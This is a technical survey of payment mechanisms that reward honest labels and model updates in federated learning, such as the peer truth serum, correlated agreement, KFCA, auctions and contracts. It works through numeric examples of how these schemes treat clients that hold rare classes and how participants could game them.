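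The size of the improvement is uncertain. When Faltings and colleagues repeated the test without a bonus and paid 1 cent instead of 5, the error with the false average was 2.84, about half as large as before. A mean also hides mistakes that cancel out, so one worker's answer of 14 and another's of 54 would average to the correct count. That is acceptable for counts, but labels such as "healthy" and "diseased" can't be averaged.

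The experiment did not test rare classes either. It used one image and a false hint, and anyone who counted carefully could find roughly the right answer. A peer may look carefully for a rare disease and still miss it. The server also had to know the bias in advance. Faltings and colleagues set the bonuses at 1 and 6 cents by assuming that 60% of answers would fall near the stated average and 10% in each of four other ranges, and they acknowledge that this only approximates the serum.

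The rule's simplicity probably helped. Under the Bayesian truth serum, 28.5% of workers found the task difficult, compared with 9% under the other schemes. Lehmann reviewed more than 25 mechanisms for rewarding honesty without verification and found sparse and generally weak evidence that they work. Lehmann partly blames their complexity and doesn't yet recommend using them in science, policy or business.

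### Agreeing on the rare label

If R is public and fixed, labellers can cheat by all reporting the rare label for every item. Their reports always match, so at R = 0.05 and c = 1 each earns 20 per item, compared with 1.37 for honest work. This may be hard for anonymous online workers to arrange, but it would not be hard for a federation of ten hospitals that know each other.

Radanovic, Faltings and Jurca (2016), in *Incentives for Effort in Crowdsourcing Using the Peer Truth Serum*, close this loophole by computing R from the labellers' own reports across a large batch of similar items. They also subtract a constant:

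$$\text{pay} = \begin{cases} \alpha\,(1/R(x) - 1) & \text{if the peer also reports } x \\ -\alpha & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where α plays the role of c. If everyone reports "rare", R rises to 1 and each labeller earns nothing. Guessing also earns nothing on average, while honest labellers in the example earn 0.37α per item. The server can add α to every payment to avoid negative amounts, though it then pays guessers too.

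Rare classes that labellers might confuse with others require a large batch. For a label with a frequency of 5%, a batch of 10 items guarantees that honesty pays best only if labellers seldom confuse that label with others. A batch of 100 gives the same guarantee for almost any degree of confusion that the self-predicting condition allows. By the same formula, a label with a frequency of 0.5% would need a batch of about 1,000.

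Radanovic and colleagues tried this rule in a university course where students graded each other's quizzes for bonus points. On the third quiz, students made errors in 6.9% of grades under this rule, 10.5% under a flat agreement bonus and 12.0% under a fixed reward. Each group had only 14 to 16 students, and error rates did not differ significantly on the first two quizzes, when each student graded fewer answers.

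Labellers can still coordinate on something other than the truth. Suppose 5% of the scans come from an old scanner that leaves a visible mark, and everyone labels those scans "rare" and the rest "common". They always agree, and R stays at 5%, so they earn α per item, nearly three times as much as honest labellers. This might happen without anyone planning it, if several clients' models learn to rely on the same mark.

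Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, prove that a broad class of mechanisms cannot avoid this problem. If labellers can see such signals, which take little effort to observe, a rule that uses only their reports, with no prior knowledge of how their observations are related, cannot guarantee that honesty pays everyone the most.

Their alternative is to have a trusted expert label a few items. The server checks each labeller against the expert with some probability and otherwise pays a fixed amount. Honest work is then the best choice whatever the other labellers do. Gao and colleagues show that the server needs more expert labels if it pays for peer agreement on the unchecked items instead, at least for all the applicable peer mechanisms they knew of. Peer payments let labellers profit from coordinating, and the checks have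 to outweigh that profit.

### Payments that vary widely

The serum pays for rare labels in occasional large sums. With c = 3 euros and a cost of one euro to examine each scan, an honest labeller in the example earns about 410 euros on average over 100 scans, or 310 after costs. A labeller who calls every scan common earns 300 euros on average with no work. The honest labeller's total has a standard deviation of 80 euros, compared with 7 euros for the guesser, because it depends heavily on perhaps two confirmed rare labels worth 60 euros each. A cautious labeller might well prefer to guess, even though honesty pays about 10 euros more on average.

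In *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025) therefore propose a stricter standard, under which an honest labeller must be at least as likely as a dishonest one to earn more than any given amount. Honesty is then the better choice for anyone who prefers more money to less, whatever their attitude to risk. They find that no existing peer mechanism naturally meets this standard without strong assumptions, and they design one that does when there are only two possible labels.

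Variation also makes payments seem unfair. *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction* (2021) points out that people judge a payment by what they received, not by what they could have expected. A hospital that labels every scan well but is unlucky in its peers might miss both of those 60-euro payments.

The server can reduce the variation in pay by comparing each report with several peers' reports and averaging the resulting payments. If four of ten peers confirm a rare label, the labeller gets 8c instead of a 40% chance of 20c. But collecting that many labels per scan costs much more than collecting two.

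Capping the payments is less useful. The server could limit the largest payment to one euro by setting c to 5 cents, but a labeller would then gain less than 2 cents by looking at a scan. Faltings and colleagues derive a version that pays 2 − 2R(x) for a match and −2R(x) otherwise, so payments stay small even for very rare labels. But when both schemes are scaled so that looking gains an average of one euro per scan, this version's payments vary almost as much, with a standard deviation of 6.1 euros per scan against 7.3 under the serum.

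### A class that only one client knows

Paying for agreement with peers can't reward a client for recognising a class that none of its peers can recognise. If the peers' answers are unrelated to what the client sees, every report earns the same on average, so the client has no reason to examine its data. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) describes a proposed scheme for rewarding honest grades that failed for this reason. The scheme scored each grader against a number constructed to be independent of what that grader observed.

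The problem is worse when the peers all make the same mistake. Suppose one hospital can recognise a collapsed lung, but all the others call it pneumonia, which makes up 20% of labels. If the expert hospital reports a collapsed lung, no peer matches it and it earns nothing. If it reports pneumonia, it earns 1/0.2 = 5 times c. A flat bonus would also reward the wrong answer, but the serum pays extra for it because pneumonia is fairly uncommon.

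A single informed peer is enough to reverse this. Suppose 5% of items belong to a rare class, two of ten clients always recognise it, and the other eight call it common. When one of the two reports a rare item, the chance that a random peer confirms it is 1/9. The rare label makes up only 0.05/9, or 0.56%, of the peers' reports, so the expected payment is

$$\frac{1/9}{0.05/9}\,c = 20c$$

while reporting "common" would earn about 0.9c. Under a flat bonus, the rare label would earn 0.11 and the common one 0.89. So the serum can reward knowledge that only a small minority share, although the payment comes as 180c one time in nine and nothing otherwise. Without the second client, the expected payment for the rare label falls from 20c to zero.

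For a sole holder, the server needs some items with known answers. Goel and Faltings (2019), in *Deep Bayesian Trust*, mix such items into the work of a few labellers and pay

$$\text{pay} = \beta\left(\sum_{g} a_g - 1\right)$$

where β sets the level of pay and $a_g$ is the labeller's accuracy on items whose true class is g. Every class again counts equally. A labeller from the first example, with 70% accuracy on the rare class and 97.7% on the common one, earns 0.677β. Someone who gives every item the same label earns nothing.

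Only one labeller needs to see the known items. Once the server has measured how often that labeller is right about each class, it can work out a second labeller's accuracy by comparing the two labellers' answers on shared items. It then uses the second labeller to assess a third, and so on. The calculation corrects for the peer's mistakes, so a good labeller doesn't earn less for having a poor peer. But it relies on labellers making their mistakes independently, so someone who makes the same mistakes as their peer will look more accurate than they are.

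In simulations with two classes, Goel and Faltings needed only 30 known items, given to five labellers, to start a chain that reached hundreds more. A random set of 30 items would contain no example of a 5% class about one time in five, so the server should choose known items by class. The server also can't use peers that never report the rare class to assess the only client that holds it, because their answers contain no information about that class. That client has to label known examples of the class, which an outside expert has to supply.

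## Paying for agreement between model updates

Clients in a federation already send the server their models, so the server can run each model on the same unlabelled items and pay for agreement between the predictions. Liu and Wei (2020), in *Incentives for Federated Learning*, propose this for a company that has images but hasn't paid anyone to label them. Lv, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Data-Free Evaluation of User Contributions in Federated Learning*, use no shared items. They treat each parameter of the model as a question and a client's change to that parameter as the client's answer. In the simplest version of this idea, the answer is only the sign of the change, plus if training raised the parameter and minus if it lowered it.

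Clients could copy one another's answers instead of training, especially on a blockchain, where everyone can read what others submit. *Democratizing Federated Learning with Blockchain and Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Witt, Toyoda and colleagues, 2026) therefore has each client first publish a hash, a short code computed from its answers and a random number. Clients reveal their answers only after everyone has published a hash.

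### Subtracting chance agreement

A flat bonus for matches rewards clients that call every scan common. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, fixed this by subtracting the agreement that two clients would reach by chance. The server picks a task k that both clients answered, and two unrelated tasks, l from the first client and l′ from the second. Both clients then receive

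$$\text{pay} = S(r_1^k, r_2^k) - S(r_1^l, r_2^{l'})$$

where r is a client's report, and S is 1 if the two reports match and 0 otherwise. This is multi-task peer prediction, and it works only if clients can't tell which tasks will count for the bonus and which for the deduction.

In the earlier example, 4% of scans show a rare disease and labellers use the rare label for 5% of scans. Two honest labellers agree on 94.0% of shared scans, and their reports on unrelated scans would match 90.5% of the time, so each earns the difference, 0.035 per scan on average. A labeller who always reports "common" matches an honest peer 95% of the time on both shared and unrelated scans, and so earns nothing on average.

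The payments get small when one class is rare. If there are two classes, one of them with frequency π, and both labellers are right with probability a, the expected payment is

$$2\,(2a-1)^2\,\pi(1-\pi)$$

(Dasgupta and Ghosh's version omits the 2, which doesn't affect their argument.) With perfect labels, this comes to 0.5 for two equally common classes, but only 0.0198 if one class has a frequency of 1%. Dasgupta and Ghosh note that the server has to scale up the payments as one class approaches certainty. With two classes, multiplying every payment by 25 would be enough. With more classes, the same multiplier also raises the pay for telling common classes apart, so the rare class remains a small part of the total.

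Individual payments can also be negative. Adding 1 to each payment would prevent this, but labellers who never look at the scans would then earn 1 per scan, compared with 1.035 for honest labellers.

### The matrix of above-chance agreement

How much a client earns depends on how often pairs of observations occur together, beyond what chance would produce. The matrix Δ records this for every pair of labels:

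$$\Delta(a,b) = P(a,b) - P(a)\,P(b)$$

P(a, b) is the probability that one client sees a and the other sees b on the same task. In the disease example, Δ is +0.0176 when both see the rare label or both see the common one, and −0.0176 when they differ. Every row and column of Δ sums to zero, so a client that reports the same label every time earns nothing. Honest clients paid for matches earn the sum of the diagonal, 0.035.

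With two labels, honesty pays best if clients agree more often than chance. For more than two, Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016) prove in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* that honesty pays best if Δ is positive for every pair of identical labels and negative for every pair of different ones. In such a setting, which they call categorical, seeing one label makes every other label less likely to come from a peer.

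Diseases that look alike can violate this condition. Suppose diseases A and B each appear in 5% of scans, and labellers always notice that a scan shows one of them but pick the right one only 70% of the time. Then Δ(A, B) is +0.0185. Two honest labellers each earn 0.143 per scan. If both write "A" for either disease, they each earn 0.180, and the server can no longer tell the diseases apart. Neither gains by doing this alone, because a labeller who does so while the other stays honest earns 0.135.

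The condition may often fail in practice. Shnayder and colleagues checked it on 325,523 grades that students in online courses gave one another, covering 104 questions. It held for about a third of the questions with three possible grades and for none of the questions with more. Neighbouring grades are easy to confuse because grades have a natural order, but the researchers expect the same problem with similar labels such as "ape" and "monkey".

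### Correlated agreement and the flipped client

Shnayder and colleagues' solution, correlated agreement, pays for any pair of reports that occurs more often than it would by chance, even if the two reports differ. A pair scores 1 if Δ is positive and 0 otherwise.

Honest clients now collect every positive entry of Δ, so no other strategy can earn more, and clients that don't look at the tasks still earn zero. In the example with rare diseases A and B, honest labellers earn 0.180, the same as if they merged the two, so correlated agreement won't pay them for any extra work it takes to tell the diseases apart. *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021) shows that honesty is strictly best if no two rows and no two columns of Δ have the same pattern of signs, but the rows for A and B have the same pattern.

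The server also has to know the signs of Δ, and if it estimates them from the reports, a client can be paid for false labels. Witt and colleagues give an example with six tasks. One client honestly reports 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, and the other flips every label and reports 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1. Because a 1 from the first client always comes with a 0 from the second, and vice versa, the server estimates that opposite reports are positively correlated and pays for each mismatch. The second client earns 0.5 per task, the same as it would have earned by reporting honestly.

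The loophole comes from using the flipper's own reports to estimate Δ. If the server got the correct signs from another source, the flipper would earn −0.5. Flipping brings no extra money, so only a client that wants to damage the model for some other reason would do it, but the server would still pay that client in full.

Lv and colleagues' method is vulnerable to this because it estimates a separate Δ for each pair of clients. It does so because clients hold different data, and one Δ may not suit every pair. The server rounds each parameter change to one of a few levels and splits the parameters into two halves. It uses the Δ from one half to score the other, because a client would score too high if its own reports helped set its scores. When Witt and colleagues had one client flip all its signs, the model got worse, but the client still received its full reward.

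The method catches free riders that send random numbers. Lv and colleagues tested it on handwritten digits with 100 clients, each holding two blocks of images sorted by digit, so most clients had only a few digits. When at most 20% of clients were free riders, each one's weight in the average was close to zero, compared with 5% under ordinary averaging. On shopping data from Taobao, the method worked with up to 30% free riders. At 50%, free riders still got about half the weight of honest clients.

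The theory requires all parameters to behave like independent draws from one distribution. As evidence, Lv and colleagues compared two randomly chosen parameters and found no significant difference or correlation, but this is very weak evidence for a network with many thousands of parameters. The requirement matters because if some parameters predictably rise and others fall, clients can match their peers without training.

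### Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement

Witt and colleagues return to paying only for exact matches in Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement (KFCA). The server doesn't need to estimate Δ, so it can pay clients as soon as it has compared them with a few peers. One version compares predictions on shared items and the other compares the signs of updates. The scoring rule's use in federated learning is new, but Shnayder and colleagues had already analysed the rule for several labels, and it still requires a categorical world.

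The proof is short. Suppose the first client reports f₁(a) when it sees a, and the second reports f₂(b) when it sees b. Their expected pay is

$$E(f_1,f_2) = \sum_{a,b} \Delta(a,b)\;\mathbf{1}\{f_1(a)=f_2(b)\}$$

so they collect the entry of Δ for every pair of observations that they turn into the same report. Honest clients collect all the diagonal entries, which are positive, and none of the others, which are negative. If one client misreports a label, the pair loses a positive entry. If both merge two labels, they pick up negative ones.

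The exception is a shared relabelling. If every client calls cats "dogs" and dogs "cats", their reports match as often as before and they earn the same. Witt and colleagues rule this out by assuming that most clients are honest. If a share λ of clients relabels, the difference between an honest client's pay and a relabeller's is (1 − 2λ) times a positive number, so honest clients earn more as long as λ is below one half.

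They also prove that honest clients keep earning positive amounts if fewer than half of the clients are malicious, but only for two equally common labels with the same error rate α for both. An honest client's expected pay is then

$$(1-2\lambda)\left(\tfrac{1}{2} - 2\alpha(1-\alpha)\right)$$

At an error rate of 10%, this is 0.32 without attackers, 0.19 if 20% of clients flip their labels, and 0.03 if 45% do. With more than two labels, the tolerable share of attackers depends on which classes honest and malicious clients confuse, and there is no general threshold. Assuming that labels are equally common excludes rare classes, though it may be reasonable for the signs of updates.

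### Tests of KFCA

Witt and colleagues compared KFCA's payments with exact Shapley values for ten clients that trained on handwritten digits. The five settings were identical data, different mixes of digits, different amounts of data, wrong labels, and noisy images. On average, KFCA's payments were closer to the Shapley values than correlated agreement's were, and KFCA took far less computation.

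This is weak evidence about rare classes, because no client was the only one with images of a class. Even in the setting with different mixes, every client shared its main digits with another client, and a fifth of its images came from the other digits. Exact Shapley values based on overall accuracy would also have underpaid a client that was the only one with a class, so agreement with them wouldn't have shown that the client was paid fairly.

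The second test used a production line for circuit boards, where cameras check whether components are in place. Five clients trained on 672 images in total. KFCA paid the one client with poor data less than the other four, which received similar amounts. This is the right outcome, but the test included only one client with poor data, and the task has only two classes.

The largest test involved language models for general text, finance, medicine and code. Clients trained adapters, small sets of extra parameters, and left the rest of the model unchanged. The server compared the signs of the adapter updates:

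| What the client sent | Reward |
|---|---|
| Honest update | 0.21 to 0.45 |
| Honest values for 75% of parameters, random for the rest | About half the honest reward |
| Honest values for 50%, random for the rest | About a quarter |
| Zeros or random numbers | 0 |
| Honest update with all signs flipped | −0.37 to −0.46 |

The ordering is as intended, and the signs of Δ were correct in all ten rounds in every domain. But the amounts don't quite fit the scoring rule. A client that is honest on 75% of parameters should earn 75% of the honest reward, and a client that flips every sign should lose exactly what an honest client earns, so the smallest penalty should have been 0.21. Witt and colleagues don't explain the differences.

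Resending an old update earned a client less than honest training, and older updates earned less than newer ones, but the client was still paid something. The most recent update tested was two rounds old, so a free rider that resends last round's update might earn more than any in the test. The clients also had random, equally large shares of the same data, which is the easiest case for a method based on agreement.

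### What it costs to neglect a rare class

Paying for agreement can favor a model that finds rare cases over a more accurate one that misses them. Liu and Wei prove that the more accurate of two models earns more if there are two equally common classes, the clients' errors are independent, and Δ has the right signs, but it may not earn more without such conditions. For example, if a class makes up 1% of the items, a model that never predicts it is 99% accurate but earns nothing. A model that finds 70% of the rare cases and wrongly flags 2.3% of the others is 97.4% accurate, but it earns 0.009 per item when paired with an equally good peer.

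The picture changes when there are several classes and a client can earn most of its pay from the common ones. Suppose all clients see every label perfectly. A rare class has frequency p and a common class has frequency q. One client reports the common label whenever it sees the rare one, and is otherwise honest. It gives up Δ(rare, rare), which is p(1 − p), and picks up Δ(rare, common), which is −pq. Its expected loss per item is

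$$p(1-p) + pq = p\,(1-p+q)$$

For p = 0.01 and q = 0.5, the loss is 0.0149. If a third class makes up the remaining 49%, an honest client earns 0.51 per item, so neglecting the rare class reduces its pay by 2.9%.

Suppose the server pays 1,000 euros for honest reports on 1,000 shared items. A hospital that neglects the rare class loses 29 euros of that payment, but it saves 50 euros if it has 50 scans of the disease and careful labelling costs one euro per scan. KFCA's proof still holds because it compares payments before subtracting the cost of effort. To make careful labelling worthwhile, the server would have to raise the hospital's pay to about 1,700 euros, nearly all of it for labels that the hospital already gets right.

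Neglect also gets cheaper as others join in. If a share λ of a client's peers neglects the rare class in the same way, the client's loss from doing so falls to

$$p\,\bigl[(1-2\lambda)(1-p)+q\bigr]$$

In the example, a client that neglects the class loses 0.005 per item if half its peers also neglect it, and close to zero if three quarters do. If all of them do, a client earns 0.0049 less per item by reporting the class honestly than by neglecting it. With only two classes, q equals 1 − p and a client never earns less by reporting honestly than by neglecting the class, however many peers neglect it.

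In the same example, neglecting the rare class would cost the client half its pay if the score for each match were divided by the label's frequency, as in the peer truth serum. *Reward-Based 1-bit Compressed Federated Distillation on Blockchain* (Witt, Zafar and colleagues, 2021) had already applied the serum to clients' predictions, with the stated aim of paying more for uncommon samples. KFCA drops this scaling, so it doesn't require knowing how often clients report each label. That makes it simpler to run but removes the bonus for the rare class.

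### Rare classes in the signs of updates

When clients report only the signs of their updates, the server doesn't see classes. A rare class mostly affects the parameters that the model uses to recognise it. Clients with no examples of the class tend to push some of these parameters one way, while the client with examples pushes them the other way. The signs don't record the strength of that client's push, which may be ten times that of the others.

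Suppose plus and minus signs are equally common, and two ordinary clients agree on 70% of parameters. Each earns 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20. A client with a rare class also agrees with its peers on 70% of nine tenths of the parameters, but on only 30% of the remaining tenth, which concern the rare class. It agrees on 66% overall and earns 0.16, a fifth less than an ordinary client, because it has learned something the others haven't. Δ still has the right signs, because the client agrees with its peers more often than chance overall, so checking the signs wouldn't reveal the problem.

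Witt and colleagues' main evidence on uneven data is a check of this kind. They split the digit images among five clients at five levels of unevenness, and the signs of Δ were correct for all ten pairs of clients at every level. For the most uneven split, where the joint model reached only 56% accuracy, they also report rewards of 0.039 for an honest client and −0.039 for one that deviates. The second reward follows from the first, because a client that flips its signs always earns the exact negative of the honest reward. The honest client's reward is far below the 0.21 to 0.45 in the adapter test, so payments would need a larger multiplier to cover the same costs.

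The paper doesn't break the rewards down by client or by class, so it is unclear whether clients with unusual digits earned less than the others. For a set of news articles, it reports results only for moderately uneven and more even splits. In the most uneven of these, honest clients earned 0.150.

Witt and colleagues acknowledge that the reward falls to zero if two clients have no classes in common. Under KFCA, as under the peer truth serum, a hospital can't earn a reward for recognizing a disease that none of its peers recognize.

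## Setting payments when costs and data are private

If only one hospital can recognise a disease, the server needs correct labels from an expert before it can pay that hospital. The expert will probably have time to check only a few of the hospital's labels. The server also lacks information about what careful labelling costs the hospital and whether the hospital took any care.

### A bonus for checked labels

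Suppose that careful labelling costs a hospital 2 euros per case and gives the right label 90% of the time. Careless labelling costs nothing and gives the right label 50% of the time. After the hospital has labelled all its cases, an expert checks one in ten, chosen at random, and the server pays a bonus b for each checked label that is right. The hospital's expected profit per case is

$$\text{careful: } 0.1 \times 0.9\,b - 2 \qquad\quad \text{careless: } 0.1 \times 0.5\,b$$

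Careful labelling pays at least as well as careless labelling if 0.04b is at least 2 euros, so the bonus b must be at least 50 euros. With a 50-euro bonus, a careful hospital expects 4.50 euros per case and keeps 2.50 after costs. The server has to allow this profit because a careless hospital would also earn an average of 2.50 euros per case by luck. Under limited liability, the server could recover the 2.50 euros only through a deposit.

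More generally, let c be the cost of care, m the share of cases checked, and $a_H$ and $a_L$ the accuracy of careful and careless labels. Then

$$b = \frac{c}{m\,(a_H-a_L)} \qquad\quad \text{expected pay per case} = \frac{c\,a_H}{a_H-a_L}$$

Expected pay doesn't depend on the share of cases checked. If the expert checks one case in a hundred, the bonus rises to 500 euros, but the hospital still expects 4.50 euros per case and the server spends a tenth as much on checking. However, payment becomes less predictable. A careful hospital with 100 cases would have a 40% chance of earning nothing.

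Expected pay depends on how much care improves the labels. If the cases are so hard that careful labelling is right only 70% of the time, the bonus has to be 100 euros, and expected pay rises to 7 euros per case even though the labels are less accurate.

### Why rare classes cost more to check

If 1% of cases show a rare disease, the expert has to check an average of 100 random cases to find one. At 10 euros per check, finding each rare case costs the server an average of 1,000 euros. The server could save money by checking only the cases that the hospital labelled rare, but it would miss every rare case labelled common. An expert who can confirm a rare disease may also charge more or need a further test.

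A flat bonus no longer works either, because a hospital that calls every case common is right 99% of the time, while the careful hospital is right 90%.

The server can solve this by dividing the bonus by the frequency of the true class, much as the peer truth serum does. With a base bonus of 25 euros, a correct common label pays 25/0.99, or about 25 euros, and a correct rare label pays 25/0.01, or 2,500 euros. A hospital that is right 90% of the time on both classes expects 0.1 × (0.9 + 0.9) × 25 = 4.50 euros per case, while one that always gives the same label expects 2.50 euros.

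These amounts are the same as before, so rewarding the rare class needn't raise average pay. But half of the careful hospital's expected pay now comes from the few rare cases that the expert checks. If ten of the hospital's 1,000 cases are rare, the expert has a 35% chance of checking none of the ten.

### Auctions that take quality into account

To set the bonus, the server has to know how much careful work costs clients. In a reverse auction, clients reveal something about their costs through their bids. Deng, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Federated Learning With Quality-Aware User Incentive and Auto-Weighted Model Aggregation*, propose an auction called FAIR that selects clients on quality as well as price. Before each round, the server ranks clients by estimated quality per euro bid and selects them in order until the budget runs out. The first client not selected sets the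 price per unit of quality, and each winner receives that price times its own quality.

Suppose the budget is 20 euros and five clients bid their true costs:

| Client | Quality | Bid | Bid per unit of quality | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 2.00 | 0.25 | 8 |
| 2 | 6 | 2.00 | 0.33 | 6 |
| 3 | 5 | 2.50 | 0.50 | 5 |
| 4 | 3 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 |

For each client in turn, the server multiplies the client's bid per unit by the total quality so far, including that client's. For client 4, this is 1 × 22 = 22 euros, which is over the budget, so client 4 loses and its bid of 1 euro per unit becomes the price paid to the winners. Winners never receive less than they bid. A winner's own bid doesn't affect its payment, so no client gains by bidding above its cost.

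However, a client can profit by bidding below its cost. If client 4 bids 2.70 euros instead of 3, the calculation gives 0.90 × 22 = 19.80, which is within the budget. Client 5's bid then sets the price at 2 euros, and client 4 gets 6 euros for work that costs it 3. The server pays 44 euros in total, more than twice its budget. The server can also overspend when everyone bids honestly. With a budget of 15 euros, it would still choose the first three clients and pay them 19 euros.

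Deng and colleagues miss the first problem because they define truthfulness only for bids above cost and assume in their proof that a client's bid never changes who sets the price. In this example, the server could avoid both problems by choosing the largest group whose actual payments fit the budget.

The quality estimates come from a small labelled dataset on the server, with equal numbers of examples in each class. After each round, the server finds the weights $\lambda_i$ for averaging the clients' models that give the lowest error on this dataset. It then derives the qualities $q_i$ from

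$$\lambda_i = \frac{\exp(q_i)}{\sum_j \exp(q_j)}$$

and averages them over past rounds, with recent rounds counting more. Because the dataset is balanced, a rare class counts as much as any other, if the server has examples of it.

But the weights determine only the differences between qualities. Two clients with qualities of 1 and 2 have the same weights as two with 11 and 12. If the clients bid 1 and 1.50 euros, the second client ranks higher when the qualities are 1 and 2, but lower when they are 11 and 12. So the ranking, and therefore the pay, can depend on the values where the server starts its search.

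In one simulation, 20 of 30 clients had some wrong labels and 20 had skewed mixes of classes. After 30 rounds of training on clothing images, the model reached 78.7% accuracy with FAIR's auction and ordinary averaging, and 81.8% when the server also used the learned weights. Choosing clients by data per euro gave 72.7%, choosing them at random gave 69.5%, and choosing the lowest bids gave 59.9%. This is good evidence for taking quality into account, but little evidence about strategic bidding, because the bids were random.

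### Menus of contracts

The server can also learn about costs by offering a menu of contracts. Suppose careful labels cost some hospitals 1 euro each and others 2 euros, and the server doesn't know which are which. It offers 100 labels for 200 euros or 300 labels for 400 euros. A high-cost hospital breaks even on the small contract and would lose 200 euros on the large one. A low-cost hospital makes 100 euros on either, so adding a cent to the large contract's payment would make it choose that one.

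The low-cost hospital makes a profit of 100 euros only because its costs are hidden from the server. The server can reduce this profit by buying less from high-cost hospitals. If the small contract is 50 labels for 100 euros, the server can offer 350 euros for the large one.

Contract theory usually recommends buying less from high-cost suppliers, but this could be bad for rare classes. Hospitals that need a specialist to label their scans are likely to have high costs, so the server would save money by buying fewer of the labels it most needs. A separate menu of contracts for the rare class would avoid this, as long as the server can verify which scans belong to that class. The server would still need to check the labels' accuracy, since a hospital could accept a contract for 300 labels and then produce them carelessly.

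*Managing Federated Learning on Decentralized Infrastructures as a Reputation-based Collaborative Workflow* (Wang and Zhao, 2025) discusses a scheme by Kang and colleagues that selects clients by reputation and uses contracts to buy computing power from them. Wang and Zhao object that computing power is only part of what a client contributes. Their own design adds a contribution model and penalties, and they conclude from simulations that it can divide rewards fairly when some clients are unreliable.

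### Payment for influence on the loss

*Rewarding High-Quality Data via Influence for Linear Regression* (Richardson, Filos-Ratsikas and Faltings, 2019) describes a scheme in which a buyer pays for each data point according to its leave-one-out influence, which is the rise in the model's average loss on a test set when the buyer leaves that point out of training. The buyer multiplies the influence by a constant large enough to cover the cost of collecting a point, so it needs to know an upper limit on that cost. A participant gets the highest expected payment by reporting honestly if the other participants are honest and it expects its own measurement errors to average zero.

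The scheme can also withstand some dishonesty. Suppose a share p of the n reports are honest, and people made up the rest without collecting any data. If the buyer has an independent test set, the influence of one more report is approximately

$$\text{honest: } \frac{2r(1-p)^2}{n} \qquad\quad \text{made up: } -\frac{2rp(1-p)}{n}$$

where r measures how far a model trained on the made-up data would be from the true one. Made-up reports always have negative influence, so people who send them earn nothing even if the buyer can't fine them.

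However, honest reports earn less as more participants report honestly. When p rises from 80% to 95%, the payment for an honest report falls to one-sixteenth of what it was, so a multiplier that barely covered costs at 80% would leave honest participants with a loss at 95%. The formula leaves out the benefit of averaging over more honest data, so the real decline should be less steep.

If the buyer has to build the test set from the reports themselves, honest reports earn more than made-up ones only when

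$$p > \frac{1}{2} + \frac{R_h - R_m}{2r}$$

Here $R_h$ is the error that remains when a model trained on honest data predicts honest data, and $R_m$ is the equivalent for made-up data. Made-up data can be easier to predict, for instance if everyone reports the same number. With $R_h$ = 0.3, $R_m$ = 0 and r = 1, at least 65% of reports have to be honest.

Early reports earn more than late ones. If the buyer starts with 500 uninformative points, a report that arrives after 500 others earns about an eighth as much as the first. This assumes that all reports come from the same population, so it may not apply to a hospital that joins late with the first scans of a new disease.

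The theory covers linear regression, where a model predicts a number, but not classification. The buyer receives the data points themselves, although Richardson and colleagues suggest that cryptography could keep them private. Their experiments used data on wine, air quality, crime and Parkinson's disease. A fast approximation came within 0.3% of the exact influence on average. The experiments didn't test how people respond to such payments.

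### Paying for a typical mix of classes

Pang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-quality Participation From Federated Learning Agents*, pay clients more if their mix of classes is close to a reference mix. Federated averaging tends to work less well when clients' data differ, and Pang and colleagues derive a limit on the resulting error that grows with the square of the mismatch. They measure client k's mismatch by a Wasserstein distance, another name for the earth mover's distance:

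$$\delta_k = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \left|p_k(i) - p_{\text{ref}}(i)\right|$$

where $p_k(i)$ is the share of class i in the client's data and $p_{\text{ref}}(i)$ its share in the reference. The server pairs the client with a random peer k′ and pays

$$f\!\left(\frac{Q}{\Phi\,\delta_k^2 + \Phi\,\delta_{k'}^2 + \Upsilon}\right)$$

where f is an increasing function, the server chooses Q, and Φ and Υ depend on the model and how it is trained.

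This measure penalises rare-class clients. A client with a single class has a mismatch of 1 minus that class's share of the reference, so the rarer the class, the lower the pay. In the example where A and B hold only the common class and C holds only the rare one, if the reference is 95% common and 5% rare, A and B each have a mismatch of 0.05 and C has a mismatch of 0.95.

If Φ = 300 and Υ = 200, the low ends of the ranges that Pang and colleagues give, and pay is proportional to the fraction, A and B each get 3,848 of the 10,000 euros and C gets 2,304. This is much more than the 464 euros C received when the server scored it by overall accuracy. The increase comes only from the constant Υ, which makes payments more equal, and doesn't depend on how much the model needs C's data.

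The payments also encourage clients to collect the wrong data. If C added common scans until they made up half of its data, its pay per round would rise by 80%, although A and B already supply plenty of them. If A added enough rare scans to match the reference exactly, its pay would rise by less than half a percent.

A balanced reference would give all three clients a mismatch of 0.5 and the same pay. That would remove the penalty, but C would still get no bonus for being the only client with its class. Huang and colleagues' FedEMD uses a similar distance but favours unusual clients early in training.

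Pang and colleagues tested the payments on four image datasets in which all classes were equally common. When the other clients kept to their best choices, a client earned the most with a mismatch between 0.23 and 0.33, depending on the dataset. But they calculated these earnings from their own formulas for pay and costs, so the result doesn't show that real clients would respond this way.

### False reports about data

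Clients can lie about their class mixes if the server relies on them to report their own. Pang and colleagues make the reference mix public, so C could more than double its pay by claiming to match it. They try to encourage honesty by comparing clients with random peers, but the payment formula uses a theoretical limit on the difference between two clients' losses, and that limit depends on the class mixes. Under FedEMD, clients would instead have a reason to falsely claim an unusual mix.

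Procaccia, Shao and Shapira (2025), in *Incentives in Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Agents*, look for payments that make such lies pointless. Clients report their data distributions, and the server calculates how many examples each should label so that the model will be accurate enough for everyone. It pays client i

$$p_i = c_i m_i + C_i$$

where $c_i$ is the cost per example, which the server has to know, $m_i$ is the number of examples and $C_i$ is a constant. A client that wants the model for its own use can't gain by lying. It gets its costs back either way, and a false report could leave it with a model that doesn't work on its data.

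They also prove that, for two clients and under certain technical conditions, no other truthful rule exists in which a client's report affects its pay only through the amounts of data the server requests. This rules out paying more per example to clients that say they have a rare class.

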